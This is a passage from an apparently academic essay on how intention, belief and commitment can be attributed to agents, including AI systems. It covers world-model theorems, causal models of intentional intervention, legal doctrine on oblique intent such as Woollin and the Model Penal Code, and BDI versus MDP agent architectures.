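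The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy can be optimal for goals one step ahead without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. They also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't guarantee an accurate result. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

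An agent that sometimes chooses at random must still learn a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents with random policies, if δ is below 0.5, and to environments the agent can only partly observe. The guarantee is weaker for random policies. With goals of depth 101 and δ at 0.1, the error in estimating a probability of 0.8 could be about 0.10, compared with 0.06 for an agent that never chooses at random.

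### From a model to beliefs

These theorems show that someone who knows a capable agent's policy could work out how its environment behaves. We could likewise predict high water from a ferry timetable set by the tides, but the timetable has no beliefs about the sea. Richens and colleagues say their theorem does not show what the agent knows or whether it uses a model of its environment to plan.

The recovered model is also a model of the real environment, whereas judgements of intention often depend on the agent's mistakes. Louis, for example, is cleared because he was wrong about the pedestrian. Richens and colleagues offer a variant of their theorem in which the agent performs well by the standard of its own model, and the same method then recovers that model, including its errors. But the variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently, which is much of what we wanted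 to establish.

The theorems also take the agent's goals as given. In the 2025 result, the experimenter chooses the goals, and in the 2024 result, the experimenter knows the utility. Inverse planning does the reverse, assuming a model of the environment and inferring the goal. An investigator who knows neither the goal nor the model can't simply combine the two methods, because each requires the other's result as an input.

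Even recovering the model perfectly would not settle whether an agent intentionally caused a particular success, because that depends on counterfactuals. The 2025 theorem gives only transition probabilities and the 2024 theorem gives only the effects of interventions, and neither is enough to determine counterfactuals.

The theorems give little more than a reason to look for a model in GPT-4. Ward and colleagues point to its performance on a wide range of tasks, but the theorems require much more, namely near-optimal behaviour after every local intervention or on every goal up to some depth.

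### Later experiments on language models

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) asks whether we can describe a language model as having beliefs. Smolin infers a single number from the model's answers, interprets it as the model's degree of belief in something, and checks whether it predicts the model's answers to new prompts. For highly capable models, the predictions are good enough that Smolin considers the description useful, and predictability generally rises with capability. This supports using belief-based tests on such models, but it does not show what they intend, since two agents with the same beliefs can want different things.

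*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) intervenes on the agent instead of its surroundings. It edits the written reasoning or internal activity of language models in a grid world to test whether either influences their next actions. A similar experiment would strengthen the monkey demonstration, in which GPT-4 wrote that it needed the user to say "monkey" first. If someone replaced that line with a different plan and GPT-4's messages to the user stayed the same, the written plan would not explain its behaviour. The study defines terms such as "belief" and "commitment" by what it measures, so its results bear on intention only as far as those measurements do.

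Another approach is to ask a model which of its outputs it intended. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers forced a model's reply to be a random word. The model typically said, correctly, that the reply was unintentional. It might have inferred from the conversation what it would have said, as an outside observer could, or it might have used an internal record of the reply it had been about to give. We could test this by altering that record while leaving the conversation unchanged. If the model then said it had intended the random word, its answer must have depended on the record.

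In that experiment, "intention" means only the model's prediction of its own output. A model could intend to say "ambulance" in this sense without intending that anyone get to hospital. To test for the second kind of intention, an experimenter would still have to guarantee that help was coming and see whether the model's advice changed.

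## Finding an agent and its aim in observational data

To guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy, we must control the agent's environment, but often we have only records. Suppose an energy company has one reading from each of many houses, giving the weather, whether the heater was on and the room temperature. The readings have no time order, and nobody knows what the residents value. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) proposes a way to infer from such data that an agent was acting. "Teleological" means concerned with purposes. However, the method still needs experiments to find out what the agent was aiming for.

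### What the model has to do

Compagno and Zennaro set seven requirements for a model of an agent that intervenes in a causal system:

1. Causal grounding: we can describe and test the system without the agent, then add different agents to the same model.
2. State-awareness: the agent's action depends on some state of the system.
3. Goal-directedness: the agent makes some state as probable as it can.
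4. Explaining data: the model accounts for dependencies that the causal model without the agent does not predict.
5. Discriminating intentions: the model helps us separate the effects the agent wanted from the others.
6. Acyclicity: the model contains no causal loops.
7. No time dimension: the model works with independent records in no particular order.

They object to three simpler ways to represent an intention. One is to put it in the heater's background factor. But background factors are normally independent of one another, so the heater would run as often in good weather as in bad. If we let the heater's factor depend on the weather's, we reproduce the data but still don't represent what the agent responded to or wanted.

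An ordinary variable, such as "wants to turn up the heating", would instead create a cycle in the causal graph. It has to depend on the temperature to explain why the heater is off on warm days, but the heater also affects the temperature. Time steps remove the cycle, because the temperature at eight o'clock can affect the heater at nine. This requires records in time order, though, and even then, residents who expect a cold evening may turn on the heater before the room gets cold.

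### The intentional intervention

Their solution is to pair two copies of the causal model. One copy describes what would have happened if the agent had not acted. The other, whose variables carry a star, describes what did happen. To build the pair, we choose a variable *X* that the agent controls and one of its effects, *Y*, and then:

1. Copy every variable and equation, and give both copies the same background factors, with their probabilities updated on the value of *Y*.
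2. In the starred copy, replace the equation for *X*\* with *X*\* = *f*(*Y*).

Compagno and Zennaro call this operation an intentional intervention and the resulting pair a structural final model. The action depends on the unstarred *Y*, the value *Y* would have had without the agent. In an ordinary counterfactual, we observe what happened and calculate the alternative, whereas here the agent anticipates the alternative and we observe only the result of its action. An ordinary intervention that sets *X* to a constant is the special case in which *f* does not depend on *Y*.

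### The room that is always warm

Let *W* be 1 in good weather and 0 in bad, and let *H* be 1 if the heater is on. The temperature is *T* = *W* + *H*, where 0 is cold, 1 is warm and 2 is hot. The heater stays off unless someone turns it on, and the resident's rule is to turn it on if the room would otherwise be cold:

| Weather | Heater without the agent | Room without the agent | Observed heater | Observed room |
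|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Off | Cold | On | Warm |
| Good | Off | Warm | Off | Warm |

The company sees only the weather and the last two columns. In the causal model without an agent, arrows run from the weather and the heater to the temperature, and nothing connects the weather to the heater, so the weather and the heater should be independent. If half of all days have bad weather and the heater runs on half of all days, it should run on about half of the days with bad weather, but it runs on all of them.

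This dependence between *W* and *H* is the evidence for an agent. It violates the Markov condition, which requires variables to be independent in the data wherever the diagram implies that they are. In the paired model, the dependence comes from a path through both copies. The background factor for the weather affects *W*\* directly and *H*\* through *W* and *T*. An appendix lists *H*\* and *W*\* as independent in the paired model, but this must be a slip, because Compagno and Zennaro's proof relies on that path.

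The observed temperature also doesn't vary with the heater, even though the heater warms the room. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) discusses control systems that violate Faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only when the causal diagram implies that they are. An analyst who tried to learn the causal model from these records alone might conclude that heaters don't affect temperature. The analyst has to get the model from another source, such as tests in an empty house.

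Compagno and Zennaro also simulated 10,000 readings, and a statistical test detected the dependence. Without the agent, the simulated heater comes on at random half the time. In a quarter of cases, the weather is bad and the heater would have come on anyway. The room would have been warm, so the agent's rule sets the heater to off, and the room ends up cold. The agent is detectable, but it doesn't meet the goal-directedness requirement, because a better rule would keep the room warm every time.

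### An agent, a thermostat or a missing arrow

An unexpected dependence means either that an agent intervened or that the causal model lacks an arrow, as Compagno and Zennaro acknowledge. A light sensor that switches on the heater under dark skies would produce the same table. The evidence for an agent is therefore only as strong as our reasons for ruling out such a link.

More causes of temperature would help distinguish a resident from a light sensor. If guests also warm the room, a resident who responds to the expected temperature will use the heater less when guests are there, while a light sensor will not respond to them. Compagno and Zennaro's proof covers this case, since the resident's use of the heater should then depend on every other cause of the temperature.

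A thermostat would pass this test too. In *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, Compagno (2024) accepts that we could describe room temperature as a thermostat's intended effect, and that such models can't establish by themselves that something is an action. The researcher has to decide that beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with the later claim to detect agents. The method detects regulation, and to tell a resident from a thermostat we would also need to see, for example, what each does when a cooler replaces the heater.

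Some systems regulate themselves without even a simple controller such as a thermostat. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021) studies systems, such as a filling bathtub and a network of chemical reactions, in which a variable responds to a lasting disturbance and then returns to its original value. It explains why the usual interpretation of causal discovery output can be misleading when such a system is at equilibrium.

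The method can also miss real agents. An agent that acts at random creates no dependence, although it may change how often the heater runs. One that does exactly what would have happened anyway leaves no trace in the data. Compagno and Zennaro compare this to a person who lowers an arm at the speed an anaesthetised arm would fall.

### Warmth or a cheap bill

An earlier version of the heater example shows how passive records can say something about aims as well. Compagno (2023), in *Final models*, adds an electricity bill, which is high whenever the heater is on. Each aim rules out some combinations:

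| Weather | Heater | Room | Exactly warm | Never hot | Never cold | Low bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Off | Cold | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Good | Off | Warm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bad | On | Warm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good | On | Hot | No | No | Yes | No |

Compagno concludes that the heater depends on the weather if the resident cares about temperature, and is independent of it if the resident cares only about the bill. The first claim is too strong, because a heater that never runs is independent of the weather, yet it suits a resident who only wants to avoid a hot room as well as one who wants a low bill. But if the heater runs in all bad weather and never in good, a desire for an exactly warm room explains the data better than a desire for a low bill.

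### Pleasure or lung damage

Smoking causes pleasure and lung damage, but we can't tell from the independencies in passive data which one people smoke for. In a model without an agent, pleasure and damage are dependent, and they become independent once we know whether the person smokes. Models in which people choose whether to smoke based on pleasure alone, or on damage alone, imply exactly the same independencies.

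Compagno and Zennaro therefore experiment on the effects of smoking. They conclude that people smoke for pleasure if smoking stays the same when they change the damage but changes when they change the pleasure. In their simulation, people smoke if pleasure, *P*, would be above 1 without their intervention. By their equations, about 60 per cent smoke. Setting damage to 0 leaves that figure unchanged, while setting pleasure to 0 reduces it to zero.

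Compagno and Zennaro's simulation suggests that we could learn more about an agent's aim from passive data if we already knew the size of each effect. Smoking adds 0.5 to pleasure and 0.3 to damage, but simulated smokers have about 2.06 more pleasure than non-smokers and only 0.3 more damage. The difference in pleasure is larger than the effect of smoking because people who would have had more pleasure anyway choose to smoke. Another common cause of smoking and pleasure could produce a similar excess, so we would have to rule that out. Compagno and Zennaro leave discovering aims from observational data to future work.

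The simulated rule is also a strange model of someone who seeks pleasure. If we guaranteed everyone a pleasure level of 2, they would all smoke, even though someone who smoked only for pleasure would have no reason to. The heater follows the opposite rule and comes on when the room would otherwise be cold. But if a broken window kept the room cold whatever the resident did, the heater would run without warming it. In both cases, *f* depends on what would happen without the action, not on what the action would achieve.

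An action can depend on an effect that the agent does not aim at. Suppose 100 people value the pleasure of smoking at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and each counts the lung damage as a loss of 40. The 60 who value the pleasure at more than 40 smoke. If we removed the damage, all 100 would smoke. Smoking depends on the damage because the damage deters people, so the experimenter has to check which way behavior changes as well as whether it changes.

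Intended effects are harder to identify when one effect causes another. In *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, Compagno (2024) considers people who practise sport. Sport makes them lose weight, losing weight makes them fit, and being fit makes them live longer. Sport also wins them medals. To test whether they want medals, we could ban them from competitions and see whether they keep practising. To test whether they want to be fit or only to lose weight, we have to block fitness but not weight loss, because blocking weight loss would prevent fitness too. If they keep practising, neither fitness nor a longer life was necessary to their decision, and weight loss remains a possible aim.

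Compagno suggests that records of people who do and don't enter competitions could replace the ban, provided we adjust for common causes such as age. But people who care about medals are more likely to enter. If those who never enter still practise, we learn that they don't need medals as a reason, but little about those who do enter.

### What the agent must know

Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the true causal diagram. This assumption doesn't exclude mistakes such as turning on the heater when the room would have been warm anyway, though they say it does. A resident may know that weather affects temperature and still misjudge today's weather. To predict the temperature exactly, the agent also needs to know the equations and the relevant background factors.

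The assumption matters most when the agent is wrong about causes. Compagno writes in *A Counterfactual View of Intention* that if he performed magical rites to stay healthy, his intention would not be observable, because the rites would have no effect. But if he performed them only when he felt ill, we would notice in the data that the rites depend on illness. We still could not name his aim, because the definition requires *Y* to be a real effect of *X*. For the same reason, the man who plants a fake bomb could not count as aiming at an explosion, although he intends one under Ashton's requirements.

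The other assumption is that the agent acts much faster than the background factors change, so that both copies can share them. Suppose good and bad weather are equally common, and the weather changes with probability *q* between the resident's decision and the reading. The heater is then on in a fraction 1 − *q* of bad-weather readings and *q* of good-weather readings. If *q* is 0.1, the heater is on in 90 per cent of bad-weather readings and 10 per cent of good-weather ones, so the dependence is still obvious. If *q* is 0.5, both figures are 50 per cent and the dependence disappears, although the resident is trying just as hard to stay warm.

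### Do decision variables create cycles?

Compagno argues that we can't represent intentions as extra causes in a model, because they would have to depend on their own effects. This would be a good objection to an arrow from the actual temperature back to the heater, but not to influence models, because Everitt and colleagues define their diagrams as acyclic, and no arrow leaves a utility variable.

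We can model the heater this way by making *H* a decision, adding an information link from the weather and setting the utility to −|*T* − 1|, which is highest when the room is warm. Turning on the heater only in bad weather has an expected utility of 0, compared with −0.5 for leaving it always on or always off. The best policy therefore reproduces the whole table. The resident chooses by comparing the temperatures each action would produce, so the actual temperature doesn't have to cause the decision.

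Compagno and Zennaro's model is acyclic for a different reason. Arrows between the two copies run only from the unstarred copy to the starred one. The model's main advantage over the influence model is that it needs no utility function and includes what would have happened without the agent. The influence model has no built-in default because it has no equation for the heater until we supply a policy.

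### Does a causal model turn an agent into a mechanism?

Compagno's philosophical argument starts from a dilemma. If intentions are causes, human action looks mechanical, and if they are not, it seems mysteriously outside nature. Following Anscombe, Compagno treats intention as a way of describing events. For example, a boulder that rolls past a tree misses it, but only something with an aim can fail to hit it. Compagno also adopts the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's idea that to act is to interfere with the course of the world, which is why the model compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

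Compagno argues that intentions can't be causes, for two reasons. First, causes work forwards in time, but an aim lies in the future. Second, a cause produces all its effects alike, but a smoker aims at only some of the effects of smoking. *Intentional Actions and Final Causes* defends the related view that acting for an end is a precondition of our ability to represent and consciously initiate actions, not a result of it.

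Neither of Compagno's reasons refutes Davidson, who held that reasons are causes. Bob expects the insurance money before he lights the fire, so his expectation can cause the fire without causation running backwards in time. The causation can also be selective, since the prospect of the payout led him to light the fire and the prospect of losing Alice's car did not.

The paired model is also open to the objection that it reduces the agent to a mechanism, because its agent is the function *f* and the complete pair is an ordinary structural causal model. An influence model leaves the choice open until someone selects a policy. But in both frameworks, the final equation only describes how the choice depends on circumstances. Bob can have a reason for burning his garage even though we can predict that he will burn it if the insurer pays.

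Compagno's objection to assuming rationality is stronger. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test implies that a smoker who thinks the harm outweighs the pleasure, but smokes anyway, intends none of the effects. Compagno and Zennaro don't require *f* to be optimal, so they can conclude that she smokes for pleasure, against her own better judgement, if she would stop if cigarettes gave her no pleasure but carry on if they did her no harm.

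## Foreseen side effects, plans and accidental success

Bob knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car, but he doesn't intend its loss under the tests that compare expected utilities. Criminal law, by contrast, sometimes treats a result as intended because the person foresaw it. The tests also do little to account for how people make plans and stick to them, or how they sometimes get what they want by accident.

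### Practically certain results in law

English judges follow a rule from *R v Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. A man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the child. Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury, so the jury had to decide whether he had intended a serious injury that he did not want.

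The trial judge began with a direction from an earlier case, *Nedrick*, in which a man had poured paraffin through a front door and lit it, killing a child. Under that direction, jurors may infer intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was "a virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)" as a result of what the defendant did, and that the defendant realised this. The next day, however, the judge told the jury that it was enough if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and the jury convicted him of murder. The House of Lords reduced the conviction to manslaughter because the judge had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. They also changed "infer" to "find" in the direction to make it clearer.

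Lawyers still disagree about whether foreseeing a virtual certainty is a kind of intention or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, wrote that a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result. But the direction only limits when jurors may find intention and never requires them to find it. The Court of Appeal returned to the point in 2003, in a case where the defendants had thrown a non-swimmer off a bridge into a wide river. According to a case note from the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, the court held that the law did not yet define intent in terms of virtual certainty.

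A legal commentary also titled *Woollin* traces the stronger view to Lord Bridge's judgment in *Moloney*, an earlier murder case. His example was a man who escapes his pursuers by boarding a plane he knows is going to Manchester. Lord Bridge thought the man intends to travel there even if it is the last place he wants to be. Under the counterfactual test, the man does not intend to travel to Manchester. Suppose escaping is worth 10 to him and being in Manchester is worth −3, so boarding the plane is worth 7. If he were going to end up in Manchester anyway but could escape only by boarding, staying behind would be worth −3, so he would still board.

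The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that many American states have adopted at least in part, names the two states of mind separately. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their conscious aim, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow from their action. Bob collects the money purposely and destroys Alice's car knowingly. Ashton quotes the Code's definition of "knowingly" but presents it as the definition of "purposely". The Code counts both purposeful and knowing killings as murder, and treats recklessness and negligence as less culpable states of mind.

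Whether a foreseen death counts as an intended one could soon matter more in England and Wales. In its review of homicide offences, set out in *Law of homicide* (2026), the Law Commission provisionally proposes an offence of first-degree murder that requires an intention to kill. Under the proposed wording, an intention to cause serious injury would not be enough, so more trials would depend on this question.

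### Ashton's definition of oblique intent

Ashton leaves the counterfactual test as it is and adds a definition for side effects. Suppose the agent takes action *a* and directly intends a result *r*. It obliquely intends a side effect *s* if either of these probabilities is above a threshold *t*:

General condition: P(*s* | do(*a*)) > *t*
Success condition: P(*s* | do(*a*), *r*) > *t*

The probabilities are the agent's own, and neither condition involves utility. We need to know what the agent values only to work out which results it directly intends.

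The success condition, which follows a draft bill, concerns what would happen if the person achieved their purpose. Ashton illustrates it with the man who bombs his own plane for the insurance, but gives the bomb only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding and killing the passengers. The insurer pays only if the plane explodes, so if the owner gets his money, the deaths are certain. He therefore obliquely intends them whatever the threshold, even though the bomb was unreliable.

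We can apply both conditions to Alice's car, with a threshold of 0.95:

| Situation | Probability of losing the car if Bob lights the fire | The same, given that he is paid | Obliquely intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fire always reaches the car | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Wind (0.6) or a falling tree (0.1) destroys it | 0.7 | 0.7 | No |
| The garage burns down, and the fire reaches the car, only on windy nights (0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
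| A tree will crush the car whatever Bob does | 1 | 1 | Yes |

In the third row, the insurer pays only if the garage burns down. The first three verdicts seem right. In the second row, Bob is reckless, and in the third he can't succeed without destroying the car.

The last verdict is wrong because neither condition compares the action with an alternative. Bob would obliquely intend the sun to rise tomorrow, since it will almost certainly rise if he burns the garage. The success condition also wrongly uses the intended result as evidence. Suppose Alice is suing Bob's insurer, which can afford to pay him only if she loses. If he is paid, she must have lost, so by this condition Bob obliquely intends her to lose, although his fire has no effect on the court. The English rule avoids such verdicts by requiring the harm to be a result of the defendant's actions.

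Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the missing comparison in their separate definition of blameworthiness. They calculate how much more probable the action makes the result than an alternative would, and reduce this figure if the alternative would have burdened the agent, for example by being dangerous. Leaving the garage alone takes Bob no effort, so in the second row his degree of blameworthiness for the loss of the car is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. In the last row it is 1 − 1 = 0.

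A difference in probability also falls short, because it can miss side effects that the agent caused. If Bob's fire destroyed the car an hour before the tree fell, the difference would still be 0. It would be better to keep Ashton's conditions but count only the settings in which the agent's action is an actual cause of the side effect. This would include the fire that burns the car before the tree falls and exclude the sunrise and the lawsuit.

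### Testing the threshold

Ashton lets *t* be anything between 0 and 1, so the definition doesn't specify where recklessness ends and oblique intent begins. If Bob has a 0.7 chance of destroying a car, he obliquely intends to destroy it when *t* is 0.5 but not when *t* is 0.95. English judges have disagreed about how probable the result must be. In *Hyam*, a woman burned down the house of her rival in love and killed the rival's children. The trial judge told the jury that it was enough if she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable. The House of Lords upheld her murder conviction by three votes to two, but one judge in the majority required high probability, another probability and the third a serious risk.

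Lord Steyn accepted that requiring virtual certainty would exclude some serious cases, such as a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team. Suppose the team has a 0.5 chance of reaching the bomb in time, and that if it does, the bomb has a 0.1 chance of exploding and killing someone. If the team doesn't arrive, the bomb explodes without hurting anyone. The terrorist wants an explosion, which has a probability of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. A death has a probability of 0.05, or 0.05/0.55 (about 0.09) if the bomb explodes. Neither probability of death is close to virtual certainty. Lord Steyn thought excluding such cases was tolerable because a judge can impose a life sentence for manslaughter.

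Any threshold below 1 also makes the verdict depend on how we group results. If ten cars stand near the garage and each has an independent 0.3 chance of catching fire, the probability that at least one burns is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. With a threshold of 0.95, Bob obliquely intends to destroy a car, but he does not obliquely intend to destroy any particular car. That seems acceptable, since someone who throws a grenade into a crowd need not know whom it will kill. The reverse case is more awkward. If Bob has a 0.96 chance of destroying Alice's car and an independent 0.96 chance of destroying her fence, he obliquely intends each loss but not both together, because their joint probability is about 0.92.

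### Side effects without an aim

Ashton defines oblique intent only for agents that directly intend something else. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, Bob intends none of the effects of burning his garage if he values it at exactly 10, the same as the payout. He therefore can't obliquely intend to destroy Alice's car, even if he is certain the fire will reach it.

The father in *Woollin* raises the same difficulty. He threw the child in a rage, and it is hard to name a result he was aiming at. We could add a variable for relieving his anger, but only to make the definition apply. The English jury direction doesn't require a further aim, and Ashton's general condition doesn't need one either, so it would be simpler to drop the requirement from the general condition and keep it for the success condition.

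The defence in *Woollin* also argued that the father never thought about what would happen to the child. The judge told the jurors that, if this might be true, they could easily conclude that he had not realised serious harm would follow. An epistemic state can't directly represent a failure to think about an outcome, because it assigns a probability to every setting, so the modeller would have to leave the injury out of the father's model. The English rule also requires the harm to have been virtually certain in fact, so we would have to apply the general condition twice to reproduce it, once with the defendant's probabilities and once with the real ones.

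Ashton requires the side effect and the intended result to concern different variables, so that nobody obliquely intends the opposite of what they are trying to achieve. If an operation has a 2 per cent chance of curing a patient and a 98 per cent chance of killing her, a surgeon who performs it to cure her doesn't obliquely intend her death. But if she would have lived for another month without the operation, a modeller could add a variable for whether she dies today, and the surgeon would then obliquely intend that death. Ashton thinks that a theory of intent can't excuse surgeons by itself, and that courts need separate principles such as the defence of necessity.

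### Intentions as commitments

On Monday, Bob resolves to burn the garage on Friday. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that such an intention is more than a belief combined with a desire, because it commits Bob to a plan. He won't reconsider unless something important changes. He has to work out the missing steps, such as buying petrol, and rule out conflicting plans, such as lending a friend the garage for the weekend. People need such commitments because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate their actions over time and with one another.

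The theory also distinguishes means from side effects by whether the agent would adjust his plan to bring them about. If the garage doesn't catch fire, Bob will look for another way to light it, but if the fire misses Alice's car, he won't go back with more petrol.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque put this kind of commitment into formal logic in 1990. Their central concept is a "persistent goal". An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if:

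1. It believes that *p* is not yet true.
2. It has the goal that *p* will be true later.
3. It will not drop this goal until it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will.

An agent intends an action, roughly, if it has the persistent goal of doing it knowingly. In a weaker version, the agent may also drop the goal if the reason for it disappears, as Bob might if he inherited a fortune on Wednesday. The loss of Alice's car does not satisfy the third condition, because if Bob learned on Thursday that Alice was going to park elsewhere, he would stop expecting to destroy the car and would not try to destroy it some other way.

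In the related definition that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner summarise, an agent intends a result if it has a plan that it believes will produce the result, is justified in believing this, and did not intend the opposite before carrying out the plan. They object that the logic contains neither utilities nor counterfactuals. It can therefore describe how Bob keeps his goal, but it can't be used to work out whether the payout was worth more to him than the garage.

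### Why an MDP agent needs no commitment

In a Markov decision process, the best action depends only on the present state. If the penalty for a collision is 3, for example, our car's best plan is to keep its speed while it is far from the pedestrian and brake when it is near. Once it is near, it can compare its options again without using the plan, and braking is still the better one. The car therefore acts as planned without the plan playing any part in its decision.

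This works because the rest of an optimal plan stays optimal as the agent carries it out, as long as the agent's preferences stay the same. Suppose Bob gives half weight to everything that happens after today. Burning the garage will give him a reward of −6 on Friday and 10 on Saturday. On Monday both rewards are in the future, so the plan is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 and he adopts it. On Friday the negative reward is immediate and the plan is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so he abandons it unless he is committed. A constant discount factor can't cause such a reversal, because waiting multiplies both rewards by the same number.

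Committing to a plan also reduces how much an agent has to think. Suppose burning the garage is worth 8 to Bob, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the insurer has changed its terms, which would make it worth −2. Reconsidering on Friday would save him 2 in one case out of 20, an expected gain of 0.1. If rereading the paperwork is more trouble than that, he does better to carry on. An ordinary MDP agent never faces this choice, because it is assumed to have already worked out, without effort, what to do in every state.

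### Translating between plans and policies

Computer scientists have built agents that hold intentions explicitly. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has a set of beliefs about the world and a set of desires. It chooses a state to bring about, which becomes its intention, and then finds a plan to reach it. It follows the plan and reconsiders only when something goes wrong or a better aim appears.

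*On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) shows how to translate between belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents and Markov decision processes (MDPs). Both descriptions have the same states, actions and transitions. Beliefs correspond to the probabilities that an MDP agent assigns to states, so the translation only has to relate intentions to policies.

We can derive an intention from a policy by following the policy from the present state, assuming that every action has its most likely result, until we reach a state with a higher value than its neighbours. That state is the intention, and the actions leading to it are the plan. Simari and Parsons prove that if a BDI agent always chooses the best intention and plan, its plan agrees with the optimal policy, provided it breaks ties in the same way as the agent following that policy. When results are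 uncertain, this requires the BDI agent to choose the best intention before working out how costly or likely it would be to achieve. They see this as the reason BDI agents seldom behave optimally in practice.

We can turn a plan into a policy by rewarding each step of the plan, with larger rewards for later steps. If the plan is to keep speed and then brake, keeping speed when far away gets a reward of 1, braking when near and fast gets 2, and everything else gets 0. We can then solve the MDP as usual to choose actions for the states that the plan doesn't cover. If the agent leaves the planned path, it will try to return to it.

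This reward reproduces what the agent does but doesn't represent what it wants, because it contains no penalty for a collision. The translation in the other direction can also mislead. If the penalty for a collision is only 1, the car never brakes, and it collides with probability 0.8. No further penalties can follow a collision, so the collision state has a value of 0, while the states before it have a value of −0.8. The rule therefore makes the collision the car's intention, although the car's aim is only to save time. Simari and Parsons designed the translation for building agents, and it would be a poor way to judge an agent's intentions.

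The translation is useful in practice because large MDPs can be impossible to solve exactly. In *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, Simari and Parsons ran experiments on Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent fills holes. The MDP agent did consistently better in small worlds, but not in large ones where the MDP could not be solved exactly.

A policy derived from a single plan describes the BDI agent only while it keeps the same intention. Simari and Parsons therefore suggest working out what the agent would decide in every state and making that the policy, which they admit would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly. This policy still omits the agent's earlier decisions, which can affect what a committed agent does next. Two drivers at the same junction may turn different ways because they set out for different towns. We can fix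 this by including the current intention in the state, just as we included whether the van had already loaded. Keeping the intention and reconsidering it then become actions with their own rewards, and keeping it is the best choice whenever the expected loss from reconsidering exceeds the expected gain.

### Is choosing a policy a commitment?

A defender of the simpler models could reply that an agent commits itself to its future actions when it chooses a whole policy, as agents do in Ward and colleagues' MDP representation. Ashton's requirement of such commitment then seems to be met automatically, because the policy already fixes those actions.

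The reply is reasonable for a system whose policy its developers have frozen. But such a system keeps to its policy because it can't do anything else, whereas Bratman's agent could reconsider and usually has reason not to. A car that recalculates at every step and a car that follows a stored policy also behave identically unless something changes that the model left out. If a passenger suddenly falls ill and the penalty for braking rises, the first car may stop braking, while the second brakes as before.

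The reply also attributes too many commitments to the agent. A policy gives an action for every state, including states the agent has never considered. One of Ashton's two hunters has resolved to shoot whatever comes out of the bushes and the other is still undecided, but both may shoot when something comes out. The same policy then describes them both, so the undecided hunter counts as committed to killing. Telling them apart requires a record of what each has decided so far, which a BDI agent has but a policy does not.

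A record of an agent's intention helps only if we can find it. Ward and colleagues object that BDI frameworks usually take intention as a primitive, which makes them unsuitable for assessing systems trained by machine learning. An engineer can read a BDI agent's intention from its memory because a programmer put it there. A trained network has no such entry, so we would have to infer its commitments from its behaviour, for example by interrupting it and seeing whether it resumes the same course.

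### The pedestrian who was the uncle

In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis sets out to kill his uncle and, in his agitation, runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted, planned and caused the death, but he did not run his uncle over intentionally. Philosophers call such a route from intention to result a deviant causal chain.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach this verdict by comparing Louis's options on the road. Suppose his uncle's death is worth 100 to him, killing someone with his car is worth −50, and he puts the chance that the pedestrian is his uncle at 0.001. Running the man over is worth 0.001 × 100 − 50 = −49.9, and staying on the road is worth 0. Louis would have preferred to stay on the road, so he did not intend to run the man over, and therefore did not intend to kill his uncle that way.

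The verdict is right, but it depends on Louis's dislike of killing strangers. Suppose he is so callous that killing someone with his car is worth only −0.05 to him. Running the man over is then worth 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, slightly more than staying on the road, so the definition classifies it as intended, even though he still lost control because he was nervous. Or suppose the original Louis recognises his uncle while the car is already skidding. Hitting him is now worth 100 − 50 = 50, and the definition again classifies it as intended. To avoid these verdicts, we would have to say that a driver who has lost control has no alternative.

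Ward and colleagues reach the verdict through Louis's beliefs, because in his own model the death of the pedestrian has no connection with his uncle. That no longer works if Louis allows for a small chance of such an accident and we treat the whole trip as his decision:

| Setting | Probability | If Louis sets out | If he stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan works | 0.9 | Uncle dies | Uncle lives |
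| Louis runs him over on the way | 0.001 | Uncle dies | Uncle lives |
| The plan fails | 0.099 | Uncle lives | Uncle lives |

If we ignore Louis's dislike of hitting people and the petrol for the trip costs him 1, setting out is worth 90.1 − 1 = 89.1. Staying at home would be worth more, 90, if his uncle were going to die anyway in the setting where the plan works. That setting alone is a minimal choice, so under Ward and colleagues' definition Louis does not intentionally cause the death on the road. If the petrol costs only 0.05, setting out is worth 90.05. Staying at home is then at least as good only if the death is guaranteed in both of the first two settings, so the accident counts as intentional. Whether Louis intentionally causes the death on the road should not depend on the cost of petrol.

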